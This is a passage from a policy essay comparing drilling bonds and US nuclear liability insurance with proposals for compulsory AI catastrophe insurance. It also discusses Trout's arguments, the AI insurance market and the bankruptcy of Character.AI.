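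Among the smallest fifth of drillers, 28.3% left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share went from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smaller companies that stayed cut production by about 5% when they renewed their licences. Renewals in the surrounding years had no measurable effect on production, so the paperwork itself was not the cause.

The environment benefited. Departing companies had been abandoning about 16 wells a month, which fell to about three once the law covered all companies. Fewer companies were leaving by then, but the number of wells they abandoned per 100 leases they had operated also fell, from 8 to about 2.5. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water protection rules less often after the law, while large ones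 showed no meaningful change. The theory predicts this difference, because large drillers could already have paid for the damage they caused. Boomhower reports that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

The Texas rule is directly relevant to proposals for compulsory AI insurance. The companies selling the bonds priced them according to each driller's finances and safety history, so a driller with a bad record had to pay more, improve or leave the business. Drillers therefore bore the cost before any accident and could not escape it through bankruptcy. Bonds differ from ordinary insurance, however, because the issuer can usually demand repayment from the driller, which leaves the driller with more reason to be careful than an insured company would have.

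Bonds also have to be large enough to cover the cleanup. Jacqueline Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states, the state bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. GAO's *Bureau of Land Management Should Address Risks from Insufficient Bonds* (2019) reported that in less than two years, officials identified 89 more wells on federal land that the government would have to clean up because the bonds were too small. Owners may also look for ways around the rules. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman's *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* found that wells earning little money are especially likely to pass to companies with low revenue, and that owners are less likely to plug a well once it has changed hands.

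These studies cover falls, surgical errors and abandoned wells, which are limited harms that happen every month. Researchers can count them, insurers can price them, and companies can see their competitors being sued. None of the studies measured whether liability or insurance makes an irreversible catastrophe less likely. Expecting that effect means extrapolating from ordinary accidents, which is least reliable where the damage would far exceed what any insurance policy would cover.

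### Nuclear power

The closest precedent for insuring a catastrophe is American nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would not cover the full cost of a severe reactor accident. The operator of a large commercial reactor must now buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all such reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whichever company caused the accident. With around 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability is capped at that amount, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for the rest.

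This second layer gives each operator a financial interest in the other operators' safety. If five frontier AI developers shared a similar $15 billion pool, a disaster at any one of them could cost each up to $3 billion, so they might take much more interest in one another's tests.

Nuclear insurers also send specialised engineers to inspect plants regularly, according to Trout, whose 2024 proposal for AI borrows from the nuclear system. American Nuclear Insurers, the only seller of cover for harm to third parties, gives operators its inspection reports and recommendations. A second insurer, which the utilities own, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out its own inspections and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive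 and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Trout treats this as a success for insurance and self-regulation, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects every plant and can shut it down. The institute's power over that utility came partly from its ability to inform the commission, and Trout lists the constant threat of regulation among the reasons self-policing worked. The timing also suggests that insurance alone doesn't explain the success. Operators had been insured under the Act for two decades when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, and the industry created the institute in response to that accident.

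No American reactors are uninsured or unregulated, so there is no comparison group, and the safety record cannot establish whether inspections prevent accidents. If the chance of a severe accident were 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have about a 64% chance of avoiding one for 45 years. If the risk were twice as high, the chance would still be 41%. The clean record since Three Mile Island is therefore encouraging, but it would not be very surprising even if the inspections had achieved little.

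The amounts would also have to be much larger for AI. Trout suggested that raising a developer's liability cap far above about $200 billion would probably not make the developer more careful. That figure is more than 12 times the nuclear total and well beyond what a private insurer would cover on its own.

### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose fear of lawsuits would lead a company to cut its risk by 30% without insurance but by only 10% with it. The insurer's inspections and conditions would then have to cut the risk by more than another 20 percentage points to make the public safer than if the company were uninsured.

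Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tries to identify when insurers prevent accidents. He admits that both sides of the debate, himself included, had mostly been collecting examples. Supporters point to insurers that audited their customers, paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter rules. Critics point to insurers that underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

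Trout argues that insurance can improve safety only if something is already making companies too careless. A company may be careless because it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, expects a government rescue, has overconfident founders, or is racing its competitors for customers. Trout finds several of these problems in frontier AI. Insurance has less to add for small risks and for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, who can punish the company by leaving. It can help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders.

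The insurer must then have the means and the motive to reduce the risk. Whether it does depends on the type of risk, customer and insurer, and on the structure of the market. In a crowded market, an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals, and one that imposes strict conditions may lose customers to a laxer competitor. Trout therefore wants a single specialised insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers, to cover a few large developers only for catastrophes. He would not let a developer satisfy the law by insuring itself through a subsidiary. He expects none of this to happen unless legislators require it.

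Trout carefully explains why the nuclear insurance system might have worked when other kinds of insurance did not. But he relies on theory and case studies, and does not measure how much safer an insurer would make an AI developer. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the idea, though he says the company did not fund the research.

### The AI insurance market and a bankrupt developer

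Trout notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Some insurers are also becoming wary of much smaller AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional wording that insurers can add to a business's general liability policy to exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. Specialists have begun to cover some AI risks. Armilla, a start-up working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched cover in 2025 for businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected. A policy like that might pay when a chatbot misquotes a fare, but it gives nobody much reason to inspect a frontier developer's safeguards against someone using its AI to make weapons.

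An insurance exclusion can be useful information. A business that learns its insurer won't cover a chatbot may test it more carefully or decide not to use it. But if the business uses it without cover and can't pay for the harm, the victim is worse off than they would have been without the exclusion.

Character.AI, which ran AI companions, shows how quickly a company's money can disappear. It was once worth more than $1 billion and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle several of the families' suits. It announced its bankruptcy in October, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

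That is about 3% of the old valuation, so a court that had relied on the share price would have greatly overestimated the company's ability to pay. It is also about 13% of the $243 million that the Miami jury awarded against Tesla over a single crash. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but anyone with an unpaid claim now has to share what remains with the other creditors, unless an insurer or another defendant pays. American bankruptcy law usually allows a buyer to take a company's assets free of most old claims, so the chatbots will keep running under their new owner and most of the injury claims will stay with the bankrupt company.
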